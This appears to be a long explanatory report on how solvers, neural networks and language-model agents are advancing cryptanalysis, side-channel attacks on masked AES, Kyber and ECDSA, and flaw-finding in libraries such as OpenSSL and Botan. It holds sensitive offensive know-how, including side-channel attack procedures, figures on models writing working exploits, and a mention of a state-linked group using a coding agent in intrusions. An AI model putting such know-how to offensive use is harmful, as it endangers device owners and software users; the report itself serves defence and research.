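Designers can count active bytes, because the minimum is a valid bound even if no real trail attains it. An attacker needs a trail that exists, so the model has to follow individual bits and the exact behaviour of each S-box. *Cryptanalysis of Gleeok-128* (2025) uses seven inequalities to describe how differences pass through a three-bit S-box, which has 64 combinations of input and output difference. The eight-bit S-box of AES has 65,536, and models of that size quickly become unwieldy. *MIFA* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the solver finds the most likely trail by minimising its weight. If no solution exists, the trail is impossible. An attacker can use that too, because a key guess that leads to an impossible difference must be wrong.

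Satisfiability (SAT) solvers take true-or-false variables and logical conditions, and either find values that meet every condition or prove that there are none. Eichlseder considers them useful for finding a valid solution but less suited to minimising a quantity, because the user has to check repeatedly for a better one. The choice of solver can matter more than the idea behind the attack. Mouha and colleagues compare three ways of recovering the internal state of Bivium A, a simplified version of the stream cipher Trivium. Håvard Raddum's method took about a day, integer programming took less than four and a half hours, and a SAT solver took 21 seconds.

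Specialists have also written their own search programs for hash functions. Eichlseder describes one that guesses an undecided bit, works out what follows from the guess, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Her example is a collision for 39 of the 80 steps of SHA-512, where the attacker may also choose the function's starting value. Somebody first has to supply a layout in which only a few parts of the message differ and the differences can cancel out. The program then finds the exact differences, and after that the messages.

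Designers use the same kind of model to show that a cipher resists attack. Mouha and colleagues applied theirs to Enocoro-128v2, a stream cipher that runs 96 rounds before it produces any output. The solver took 53 seconds to prove that every trail through 38 rounds activates at least 14 S-boxes. Each active S-box contributes a probability of at most 2^-4.678, so no trail has a probability above about 2^-65. That is too low to exploit, because an attacker can try at most 2^64 starting values under one key. A similar proof against linear cryptanalysis, the other main classical technique, covered 61 rounds and took under four minutes. Earlier researchers had already shown that the cipher was safe from both techniques, but with more work. The team estimated that a programmer with minimal experience could write such a model in half an hour. By 2020 designers were regularly using these solvers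 to support their security arguments, according to *Efficient MILP Modelings for Sboxes and Linear Layers of SPN ciphers* (Boura and Coggia, 2020).

Running times are hard to predict. One change to the Enocoro model, allowing some variables to take fractional values, cut the 72-round problem from almost four days to 97 minutes but made the 38-round problem slower. An earlier team ran a solver for a month on the hash function SIMD-512 and obtained a lower bound without finding the best trail. Kaplan (2026), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of MILP Solvers for Cryptanalysis*, found that commercial solvers ran up to 94 times as fast as a free one on a 12-round model. Even an optimal trail is only part of an attack. Eichlseder notes that the best distinguisher doesn't always give the best key recovery, and researchers now write separate tools for key recovery.

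### Language models that write the search

Somebody still has to turn the cipher and the class of attacks into rules, which takes knowledge of both cryptography and solvers. Sugio (2025), in *A Study on Generative AI Prompts for Automating the Cryptanalytic Process*, proposes using a language model for this. In trials with ChatGPT in January 2024, the generated code sometimes referred to functions and structures that the cipher did not have. Sugio recommends giving the language model exact definitions of every component and asking for the program in pieces, such as the model of a single round, the connection between rounds and the quantity to minimise. Sugio had not yet measured whether this helps.

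By mid-2026 models could write such programs, though they often used them badly. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 191 tasks, most of them based on entries to NIST's contests. On schemes with no known practical attack, the models usually understood the scheme but failed because of the method they ran, most often a general solver that did not finish in time. On an 18-round version of the cipher Simon, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly worked out that it needed a differential attack or one that works inwards from both ends of the cipher, but each time it went back to a SAT solver. Claude Mythos 5, the strongest of the five, was the only model to break five of the schemes with known attacks, writing its own linear algebra for each instead of relying on a general solver.

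Other researchers are automating different parts of the process. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) tests how well coding agents can write SAT solvers. In *Theoretical Open Problems in Symmetric Cryptography*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose intermediate steps and accept only those that a proof-checking program verifies. They proved, for example, that a balanced true-or-false function of eight variables, one that gives each answer equally often, has a nonlinearity of at most 116. Nonlinearity measures how far a function is from the linear functions, which are the easiest to attack. The proof settled whether 118 was possible, so designers no longer need to look for a balanced function that reaches it.

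In all the solver work described so far, people defined the space and the machine searched it. A solver that counts active S-boxes cannot discover the multiple-of-8 test, because its model does not represent that property. An agent that does research can in principle abandon the model and write another. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, built a system of language-model agents around this difference. They had noticed that models tend to abandon a line of attack that a published paper describes as blocked, even if the obstacle comes from an assumption in the paper and not from the cipher. One agent therefore challenges such assumptions, for example that the target requires symmetric inputs. Other agents derive attacks, write the solver models and tune the code. Separate referees check each claim from scratch, without seeing the discussion or reusing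 the code. A solver can also rule out a line of attack by proving that no solution exists.

The team reports thirteen attacks that it ran to completion. Model fees totaled under $1,000, excluding the computing time for the attacks themselves. The most prominent attack found a collision for six rounds of a smaller relative of SHA-3 with a 160-bit fingerprint, a public challenge unsolved since 2011. A generic search would take about 2^80 evaluations, and the agents' attack took about 2^49.5. The agents also reduced the work from about 2^50 to 2^38.5 on a version with SHA-3's full internal state but only six rounds, compared with 24 in SHA-3 itself.

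Five more of the attacks find collisions in hash functions built from shortened AES. One covers seven rounds and ran in nine seconds on a laptop; the best earlier estimate was 2^56 operations. The attack does not affect messages encrypted with AES, because a hash function has no secret key and the attacker in this case may also choose its starting value. Two of the thirteen attacks used round constants outside the range the contest allows, so they do not solve the official problems, and the team lists them separately.

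Anyone can check the collisions in a fraction of a second, but it is harder to tell how far the agents went beyond spaces that people had mapped. People set the targets and supplied the computers, and in the SHA-3 challenge they also suggested a new way to look at the problem when the agents got stuck. The agents adapted and combined tools in new ways, but the tools were mostly familiar, such as linearising the early rounds or working inwards from both ends. Liu and colleagues describe the results as novel techniques and expect new paradigms only in the longer term. Their agents also ran on newer models than Fluri and colleagues had tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the improvement over the summer's results may come as much from the models as from how the team organised them.

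## How has machine learning changed attacks on physical devices?

Side-channel attacks use measurements of the device running a cipher, usually of its power draw or its weak electromagnetic field, which vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. The attacks described so far instead use the cipher's specification or its inputs and outputs. Neural networks are well suited to side-channel attacks because a tester with their own device can record as many labelled examples as they like and immediately check whether a prediction was right.

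### From measurements to a key

In a profiled attack, the tester starts with a device that is the same kind as the target but uses keys they control. They record thousands of traces, each a series of measurements taken while the device encrypts one message. Because they know the keys and messages, they can label each trace with a number the chip handled during encryption, such as the output of an S-box, and train a model to predict that number from the measurements. They then apply the model to traces from the target.

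A single prediction is rarely enough to identify a byte of the key, so the tester combines predictions from many traces. For each trace, the model gives a probability for each of the 256 values a byte can take. Each candidate for the key byte, combined with the known message, implies one of those values. The tester multiplies the probabilities for each candidate across all the traces and ranks the 256 results. Suppose the model typically gives the right value a probability of 1 in 200, compared with 1 in 256 for a blind guess. One trace then reveals little, but after 50 traces the result for the right candidate is about 230,000 times that for a typical wrong one.

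The usual measure of success is guessing entropy, the average rank of the right candidate over many repeated attacks. If the top rank counts as 0, blind guessing scores 127.5 and a reliable attack scores close to 0. Researchers often report how many traces from the target an attack needs to reach a score near 0.

The attack gets around the cipher's security level without revealing anything about its mathematics. The tester ranks candidates for one byte of the key at a time, so a 128-bit key takes 16 rankings of 256 candidates each, and a 256-bit key takes roughly twice as many. A longer key therefore helps little, and the defence has to be in the device or its code.

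### Masking and jitter

The main defence is masking, which splits each sensitive number into random shares. In the simplest version, the chip picks a new random number for each encryption, combines it with the secret value, and then works only with the random number and the result. Each share looks random by itself, so an attacker must combine leakage from two places in the trace. First-order masking uses two shares, second-order masking uses three, and so on. If the measurements are noisy enough, each extra share multiplies the number of traces an attacker needs.

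Random delays or an unsteady clock cause jitter, which hides the moment of the leak by shifting the same operation to a different point in each trace. The template attack, the standard profiled method before neural networks, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the measurements for each possible value. It compares traces point by point, so jitter was a serious obstacle, and specialists first had to realign the traces and pick out the informative points. A convolutional network, a type developed for recognising images, can detect a pattern wherever it occurs in a trace and can often do without this preparation.

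*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning for Side-Channel Analysis* (Masure, Dumas and Prouff, 2019) proves that masking and shuffling (running operations in random order) remain sound defences against deep learning. Such proofs assume a simplified model of the processor. *Masking Out of Order* (Desmet, Kundu and Verbauwhede, 2026) notes that modern processors do not behave as these models assume, and measures leaks from masked software on chips that reorder instructions to save time.

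### What the ASCAD data showed

Early deep learning results were hard to reproduce because researchers often kept their network settings secret, according to *Study of Deep Learning Techniques for Side-Channel Analysis* (2018). Prouff, Strullu and colleagues published their own code with that paper, along with ASCAD, a set of electromagnetic traces from an 8-bit microcontroller running AES with first-order masking. ASCAD became the field's main benchmark. The original version has 50,000 traces for training and 10,000 for the attack, all recorded under one key. A later version uses random keys and has 200,000 traces for training and 100,000 for the attack, according to *Playing with blocks* (2022), which describes it as the more realistic test.

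On well-aligned traces, Prouff and colleagues' best convolutional network did about as well as a template attack. When the team shifted each 700-point trace by a random amount of up to 100 points to imitate jitter, the template attack failed but the network still worked. They had adapted the network from VGG-16, an image-recognition network, after two newer image networks failed to extract anything useful. The main gain at this stage was less preparation, because the network could handle misaligned traces that specialists would otherwise have had to clean up.

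The number of traces needed for an attack then fell sharply. In *Exploring Feature Selection Scenarios for Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*, Perin, Wu and Picek recovered keys from every data set they tried with fewer than ten attack traces, and in several cases with one. No network needed more than eight hidden layers, and small networks also worked on raw measurements, without anyone first selecting the informative points. The gains extend to commercial devices. *Breaking a Fifth-Order Masked Implementation of CRYSTALS-Kyber by Copy-Paste*, by Dubrova, Ngo and Gärtner, cites an attack on a commercial USIM card, the kind used in phones, that needed four traces with deep learning instead of 400.

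Researchers know less about why the networks succeed. *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2025) examined a network trained on the ASCAD dataset and found that it had mostly learned the two lowest bits of the S-box's input and output. The network's internal signals predicted the other bits barely better than chance. Krček, Wu and colleagues count more than 280 papers in the field up to 2023, but say that how convolutional networks overcome misalignment still needs explaining.

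### Protected signatures and ML-KEM

Most of these networks worked on one algorithm and one implementation, and adapting them took an expert. *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2023) describes GPAM, a model that a team at Google designed to adapt without one. GPAM takes raw power traces of up to 16 million points and tunes itself to a new target in a few hours on a graphics processor. The team trained it on one chip and tested it on another.

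GPAM's main targets were four protected versions of ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme. Each ECDSA signature uses a new secret number, and someone who learns a few bits of that number for several signatures can calculate the private key. GPAM predicted the top four bits correctly in 71.86% to 96.39% of cases, depending on the version, compared with 6.25% for guessing. That was enough to recover the key, even from designs with random masks of at least 128 bits, which specialists had considered safe. On masked AES, GPAM roughly matched the best specialised attacks. All the targets were research implementations, and in the main tests the team knew the masks during training, as a chip's own designers would.

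Dubrova and colleagues attacked Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, on a small ARM processor. For each level of masking, they trained neural networks on 30,000 traces to read the 256-bit message from which Kyber derives a session key. Each attempt used four measurements of the target.

| Order of masking | Shares | Bits read correctly | Whole messages recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 99.91% | 79% |
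| 2 | 3 | 99.83% | 69% |
| 3 | 4 | 99.64% | 40% |
| 4 | 5 | 98.58% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 6 | 98.00% | 0.56% |

Because all 256 bits have to be right, a small drop in accuracy per bit makes most attempts fail. When the team repeated the fifth-order measurements five times and took a majority vote on each bit, the success rate rose from 0.56% to 87%. The chip renews its masks each time, so the errors are largely independent and the vote usually removes them. Masking also made the networks harder to train. At the fourth and fifth order, they rarely learned unless the team started them from a network trained on one fewer share.

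These figures are limited by the code the team tested. No higher-order masked version of Kyber was public at the time, so they extended first-order code themselves, and only in the part they attacked. Later work partly addresses this limitation. A paper listed by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (2023) reports recovering secret keys from another team's masked implementation, up to the third order. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Masked Kyber*, have since attacked first-order masking at a different step of decryption.

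Deep learning is not always the better tool. Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of a company that makes cryptocurrency wallets, recovered a key from one unprotected version of ML-KEM with about 40 traces and a textbook correlation test. Its *Non-Profiled Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks on ML-KEM* reports a neural method that needed about 400 traces on another unprotected version. The comparison is rough because the two implementations differ. The neural method trained directly on the target's traces, so it did not need the second device that a profiled attack uses. *A Second-Order Side-Channel Attack on Masked Kyber768* describes how the laboratory then used classical statistics against a first-order masked version. A well-chosen classical method is the right baseline, as it is for attacks on sparse lattice secrets. The case for neural networks is strongest when traces are misaligned,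 the masking is complex, or no specialist is available to choose the method.

### How far the results carry over

An attacker needs physical access to a device to measure its power consumption or electromagnetic field, as *A Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Power-based Side-channel Attacks* notes. Such access is realistic for a stolen phone, a payment card or a sensor on a wall, but much less realistic for a server in a guarded building. The attacker also needs measuring equipment and, for a profiled attack, usually a second device to train on.

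Chips from the same production line differ slightly, and a model trained on one may learn quirks that the others lack. Tests on ASCAD cannot reveal this problem because all its traces come from a single microcontroller, so *A Review and Comparison of AI Enhanced Side Channel Analysis* (2024) treats ASCAD results mainly as proofs of concept for new methods. Dubrova and colleagues also trained on the device they attacked, but this can be a fair assumption for a public-key scheme, because anyone can encrypt known messages and have the device decrypt them. GPAM's test on a second chip is stronger evidence. The position of the probe also matters, even on a single device, and *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position* (2026) covers training models that tolerate changes in it.

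Masure and colleagues explain that accuracy, the standard score in machine learning, is a poor measure of these attacks, because a model that scores badly on single traces may still find the key. Benchmarks can also make a method look better than it is. ASCAD's designers made its short traces by selecting 700 points out of 100,000, using their knowledge of the masks to find the leak. Egger et al. observe in *A Second Look at the ASCAD Databases* that very little of the vast amount of work using the data examines the data itself.

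### Certification and language models

Laboratories that certify chips have to assume a capable attacker, so they need to know what the new methods can do. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has published guidelines on machine learning in side-channel evaluation. They are part of its document AIS 46, which supports certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing security products. Evaluators under that scheme rate an attack by factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it takes. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) interprets these ratings for smartcards in the European Union. An automated tool that replaces weeks of expert work could therefore lower a chip's rating even if the chip leaks no more than before.

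Language models have begun to take over the work around the measurements, such as choosing tests, writing analysis code and interpreting results. Waligóra (2025), in *Large Language Models in side-channel cryptanalysis*, had GPT-4 semi-autonomously write and run standard power and timing attacks on real hardware to show what an operator without expertise could do. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SCA-GPT*, automated a whole assessment under ISO/IEC 17825, an international standard for leakage testing. According to the September 2026 revision, their agent completed between 87.7% and 94.6% of assessments on 13 real data sets, depending on the language model, in an average of 253 seconds, while a plain agent completed none. The difference came from specialised tools and a knowledge base the team compiled from 155 documents, which means that much of the agent's skill was recorded human expertise.

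*Revisiting a Masked AES Side-Channel Attack in half a day with AI* (Gagnerot, 2026) describes how an expert used a language model to reproduce a published attack on masked and shuffled AES in an hour. Gagnerot works for eShard, which sells the analysis platform used in the test. The original attack needed 15,000 traces. An improved version filters the signal first and uses no neural network. With 10,000 traces, it recovered the whole key in 80% of trials, while the published method never succeeded. The work took about half a day of Gagnerot's attention and 24 hours of computing, including a night in which the model tried six alternatives, all of them worse. Gagnerot still wants an expert to be in charge of such work.

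Other claims are harder to weigh. *Autonomous LLM-Orchestrated Side-Channel Extraction Against Fully Unrolled and Masked Architectures* (Gurram, Idowu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent analysing an AES circuit that performs all its rounds at once, which makes the leak hard to distinguish from noise. After a standard test gave a correlation of about 0.11, the agent switched methods and reached 0.318. The higher correlation is evidence of a leak, but it does not by itself show that the agent recovered the key.

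Faster testing also makes false alarms more likely. If a tester checks for leakage after each batch of traces and stops at the first positive result, false positives will exceed the stated error rate. *The Price of Peeking* (2026) applies tests that remain valid under repeated checking to public ML-KEM traces. Designers may be able to catch some leaks before a chip is made. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) describes a system that predicts leakage-test results from the circuit design and then generates a masked version of it.

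In all these studies, people chose the device and the kind of leak in advance, and could score the outcome in traces, correlations or ranks. Machines are thus replacing skilled labour on a narrow task that is unusually easy to measure. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated more of these choices, but for leaks that expose a user's activity rather than cryptographic keys. Their agents explored phone apps to decide which activities were sensitive, then searched Apple's documentation for system readings that might reveal them. They found 39 previously unreported ways for an ordinary iPhone app to take such readings, and could tell which of 100 apps was in use with 98.1% accuracy. Xu and colleagues left out power and electromagnetic leakage, which they say would require new measurement methods, noise models and feasibility checks.

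## What flaws have language models found in cryptographic software?

Most programs that use encryption rely on a shared library of code instead of implementing the algorithms themselves, so one programming mistake in a library can expose a very large number of users. The best-known library, OpenSSL, is in the systems of more than 95% of IT organisations, according to AISLE (2026), a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing security flaws. In 2026, language models found mistakes in OpenSSL and several other cryptographic libraries. By the autumn, researchers using language models were reporting flaws in open-source software much faster than its maintainers, who are often volunteers, could fix them.

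### How an agent looks for a flaw

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet access and ask the model to find a security flaw. The model reads the code and guesses where it might fail, such as at a length that the program never checks. It then runs the program to check the guess, adds debugging code if the result is unclear, and either gives up or writes a report with steps to reproduce the flaw. Many copies of the model work in parallel, each starting from a different file so that they do not all find the same flaw. Before the search, the model rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain something interesting, and the copies start with the highest-rated files. Finally, another copy reads each report and filters out flaws that are real but trivial.

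Most of the reported flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it has set aside. These are easy to confirm, because a checking tool called AddressSanitizer stops the program as soon as one occurs. If the input in a report triggers the tool, the flaw is real. Anthropic sent the makers of Firefox 112 reports of this kind from an earlier model, and all of them were correct. When the right answer is known in advance, a failing test can provide similar proof, for example by showing that a library accepts an altered message it should reject.

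Logic errors are harder to confirm because somebody has to work out what the program's designers intended. The program runs normally but does something they meant to forbid, such as admitting a user without a password. Some of the most serious flaws in cryptographic code are logic errors, such as a library accepting a forged certificate.

Security researchers have long used fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. But random inputs seldom produce the unusual combination of conditions that triggers some flaws. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a heavily tested video library, that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years.

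### From single finds to a dozen at once

Early finds were so rare that individual ones made news. In October 2024, Google's agent Big Sleep found a memory error in the database program SQLite, and the developers fixed it the same day, before the faulty code reached an official release. Google announced in August 2025 that Big Sleep had reported 20 flaws, mostly in open-source software.

That month the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched real open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. By DARPA's count, the seven finalists found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws, which are better evidence of what such systems can do outside a contest.

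OpenSSL was a harder target because specialists had examined its code for decades. Its maintainers published 13 flaws in 2024 and 18 in 2025, according to stack.watch's *OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library*. On 27 January 2026 they released fixes for 12 more, and OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE staff with finding all 12. AISLE staff also wrote or co-wrote five of the fixes. OpenSSL rated one flaw high severity, one moderate and ten low. Most would typically just crash a program, but the most serious might have let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. Bruce Schneier had early doubts about neural networks, which Gohr's work contradicted. In *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), he agreed that this was what successful AI security research looks like.

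AISLE says in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) that people choose the targets and supervise the system but do not search for flaws themselves. On prominent projects, people also review reports and fixes by hand, which AISLE says rarely changes anything. AISLE has a product to sell and therefore a reason to play down its staff's contribution, and the credits in OpenSSL's record do not show how the work was divided. The record is good evidence that the flaws were real, since the maintainers accepted and fixed all 12.

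### Mythos Preview and the libraries

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that later found the HAWK and AES attacks, on 7 April 2026. The same day, Carlini and colleagues reported that the model had found weaknesses in the world's most popular cryptographic libraries. Some would let an attacker read encrypted traffic or forge a certificate, the signed document that proves a website's identity. They could not describe most of the weaknesses because the maintainers had not yet fixed them, so they published a hash of each report to let readers check later that the report existed at the time.

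Later disclosures support the claim. In the library Botan, a function that should have compared two certificates compared only their identifying labels, so a program could accept a forged certificate. Anthropic reported the flaw on 27 March and the maintainers released a patch ten days later, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan*. The model rated the flaw's severity as high. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026) gives it 9.1 out of 10, which counts as critical, and traces the danger to version 3.11.0, when other code began to rely on the faulty comparison. A second flaw, in wolfSSL, would have let an attacker run a fake banking site that looked genuine to visitors. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that wolfSSL runs on billions of devices and that its developers have patched the flaw.

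The June entries in OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credit Anthropic staff with at least seven flaws, two rated moderate and five rated low. A low rating can reflect how few people use the affected feature. One of the five could have given an attacker the victim's private key, but only in an uncommon form of key exchange. In August, OpenSSL fixed nine more flaws, three moderate and six low, according to Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*. The security firm Trail of Bits found two of them while working with OpenAI.

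OpenSSL published further fixes on 29 September and 10 November, which brought the year's total to 68 flaws by mid-November, nearly four times the figure for all of 2025. This count, from stack.watch, does not include how people found each flaw, and some of the rise may come from extra attention to the library. The developers of wolfSSL attribute their own increase directly to AI. wolfSSL (2026) lists eight published flaws in one release in late 2025, 15 in the next and 22 in the one after. Of those 22, one was critical and ten were high severity.

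Different groups are also finding the same flaws. AISLE reported one OpenSSL flaw on 6 January 2026, and Anthropic independently reported it 63 days later. Four of the nine flaws in the August advisory had independent reports from at least two parties, with the second report arriving 2 to 27 days after the first.

### Cost and accuracy

Carlini and colleagues ran their agent about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total. The most serious finding was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so each cost a few hundred dollars on average, not counting human review.

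By May 2026, security firms hired by Anthropic, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% of all the findings to be real flaws and confirmed a high or critical rating for 62.4%, which means they downgraded almost a third of the real flaws. Reviewers had agreed with the model more often in a smaller check in April, when they gave exactly the same severity rating in 89% of 198 reports.

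By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, according to Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard. The confirmed findings include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or hypotheses that the model produces, before anyone has checked them. Anthropic prioritizes the candidates that look most serious, so the accuracy of the rest could differ.

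### The load on maintainers

Language models produced many bad reports before they produced many good ones. wolfSSL says the bad reports began in early 2024 and peaked around mid-2025. Seth Larson, who reviews security reports for open-source projects, explains in ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* that the false reports look plausible at first and take time to refute. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws on 1 February 2026 because so many submissions were junk. When curl returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March, it received more reports and better ones, according to its lead developer's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

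Maintainers also spend time on good reports, because they have to fix the flaws described. In May, Anthropic said that a high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records May's totals, which can be compared with the latest ones.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
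|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog tripled. Anthropic cautions that it probably misses some patches because maintainers do not always announce them. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

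Delays in reporting also cause problems. VulnCheck, a security firm that examined Anthropic's records, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and it expects more such cases as unreported findings age. HackerOne is trying to filter out poor submissions early, and a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation is preparing guidance and model policies for maintainers, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

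The wolfSSL developers now run AI tools on new code before they release it, and they report that the discovery of flaws has begun to slow as the easily found ones disappear. Their company sells the library, so it has an interest in reassuring customers. OpenSSL's figures up to November do not yet show a similar decline.

### Who has gained so far

Most of the public evidence concerns defenders. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Mozilla then used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in a single later version. Organisations that repair their own code can act much faster than volunteers who receive reports from outside. Anthropic says its business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch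 more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Attackers can use the same skills. Carlini and colleagues gave two models known Firefox flaws and asked for working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this, and attributes the improvement to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In another test, Mythos Preview selected 40 of 100 known Linux flaws as potentially exploitable and wrote successful attacks for more than half of them. Published patches can therefore help attackers, because they reveal where the flaws were and many users are slow to install them.

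In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Those attacks were on company and government networks, and there is much less evidence of attacks on cryptographic libraries. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and its only OpenSSL entry is Heartbleed, from 2014. The catalogue cannot include attacks that nobody has noticed, but it contains no evidence that criminals have exploited the flaws found in OpenSSL this year.

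### Why the hardness assumptions are unaffected

Anthropic attributes the flaws that Mythos Preview found in the libraries to programmers' errors. The Botan flaw shows why such an error isn't evidence of a weakness in the underlying mathematics. Forging a certificate should require forging the certifying authority's signature, which is a hard mathematical problem. Botan could accept a forged certificate without checking it against the authority's key, so an attacker didn't have to solve that problem. Once the maintainers restored the missing comparison, an attacker again had to forge the signature.

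Even new post-quantum schemes such as ML-DSA can fail in this way. One of the January flaws affected an OpenSSL command-line tool that can sign files with ML-DSA. If a file was larger than 16 megabytes, the tool signed only the first 16 and reported success. Someone could then change the rest of the file, and a recipient who checked the signature with the same tool would not detect the change. The fix did not change ML-DSA itself.

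### A precedent for cryptanalysis

Searching for software flaws is similar to searching for mathematical attacks, because in both tasks an agent forms a hypothesis, tests it and tries again. AISLE's first three OpenSSL findings appeared in September 2025, and within about a year the library's maintainers were publishing flaws at several times the old rate. If cryptanalysis follows the same course, there may be little time between the first notable results and the point when there are more results than specialists can review.

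The shortage of reviewers that Anthropic expects in cryptography could be worse than the one in software, because a crash confirms a memory error within seconds, while many cryptanalytic attacks need too much computation to run. Mythos Preview found its attack on reduced-round AES in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it. Repairs would also be slower, since replacing an algorithm takes much longer than patching a library. Cryptographers may also face plausible but false reports like those in the early wave, and they have no tool like AddressSanitizer for checking a written argument.

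Large programs contain many mistakes, most of them minor, and a better tool can keep finding them for some time. Nobody knows whether established ciphers contain many undiscovered weaknesses or almost none, so we cannot use the number of software flaws to predict how many mathematical ones to expect. The duplicate reports to OpenSSL may be more relevant to ciphers. If groups with similar models tend to find the same flaws within weeks of each other, a laboratory that keeps a serious attack secret should not assume that it alone will know about it for long.

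## What new mathematical attacks have language models found?

The flaws in OpenSSL and Botan were programmers' mistakes, and correcting the code removed them. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms themselves, both found by Claude Mythos Preview. Neither affects any system in use. One weakened HAWK, a candidate for a US signature standard, and its designers withdrew it the next day. The other made a theoretical attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 several hundred times faster.

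Gohr's network and SALSA learned from samples of data. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, calls this machine-learning cryptanalysis and distinguishes it from newer work that attacks the algorithm. In the newer work, a language model reads the specification and the published research, proposes an idea and tests it with programs it writes.

### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK relies on the Lattice Isomorphism Problem, the task of finding a rotation that maps one lattice onto another. HAWK's lattice is a square grid in 2*n* dimensions, where *n* is 256, 512 or 1,024 and gives each version its name. The private key is a set of vectors that generates the grid. The public key gives the lengths of those vectors and the angles between them, but not their directions. An attacker therefore knows that the lattice is a square grid but not the directions of its axes. Finding the axes is as useful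 to the attacker as finding the key.

The best earlier attack used lattice reduction, which repeatedly looks for the shortest vector in a smaller block of the lattice. By a standard estimate, searching a block of β dimensions takes about 2^(0.292β) operations, and attacking HAWK-512 required blocks of 452 dimensions.

A symmetry of a lattice is a way of moving it onto itself. Anyone can write down a few trivial symmetries for HAWK. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had shown that an attacker who knew any other could at least halve the dimension of the problem, and with it the number of bits of security, but nobody knew how to find one from a public key.

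Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, explain how the new attack does so. HAWK builds its numbers from powers of ζ, a complex number that gives 1 when multiplied by itself enough times. Replacing ζ with −ζ flips the sign of every odd power but leaves the rules of arithmetic intact. Earlier attacks on this kind of problem had used a different symmetry of the number system, complex conjugation. The new one works as follows:

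1. Let *B* be the private key, written as a matrix, and *B*′ the same matrix with ζ replaced by −ζ. The matrix *V* = *B*⁻¹*B*′ records how the two differ. The attacker doesn't know *B*, but *V* must satisfy equations whose coefficients all come from the public key.
2. The solutions to those equations form a new lattice with only *n* dimensions, half as many as the original, and *V* is one of its shortest vectors.
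3. The new lattice has the same shape for every key. It is almost a square grid, with *n*/2 + 1 axes of one length and *n*/2 − 1 axes that are longer by a factor of √2. An algorithm that Léo Ducas published in 2023 finds its shortest vectors by searching blocks of at most *n*/2 + 1 dimensions.
4. *V* supplies the missing symmetry, and van Gent and Pulles's method turns it into a key that can sign in place of the original. This takes further searches for shortest vectors, again in blocks of at most *n*/2 + 1 dimensions.

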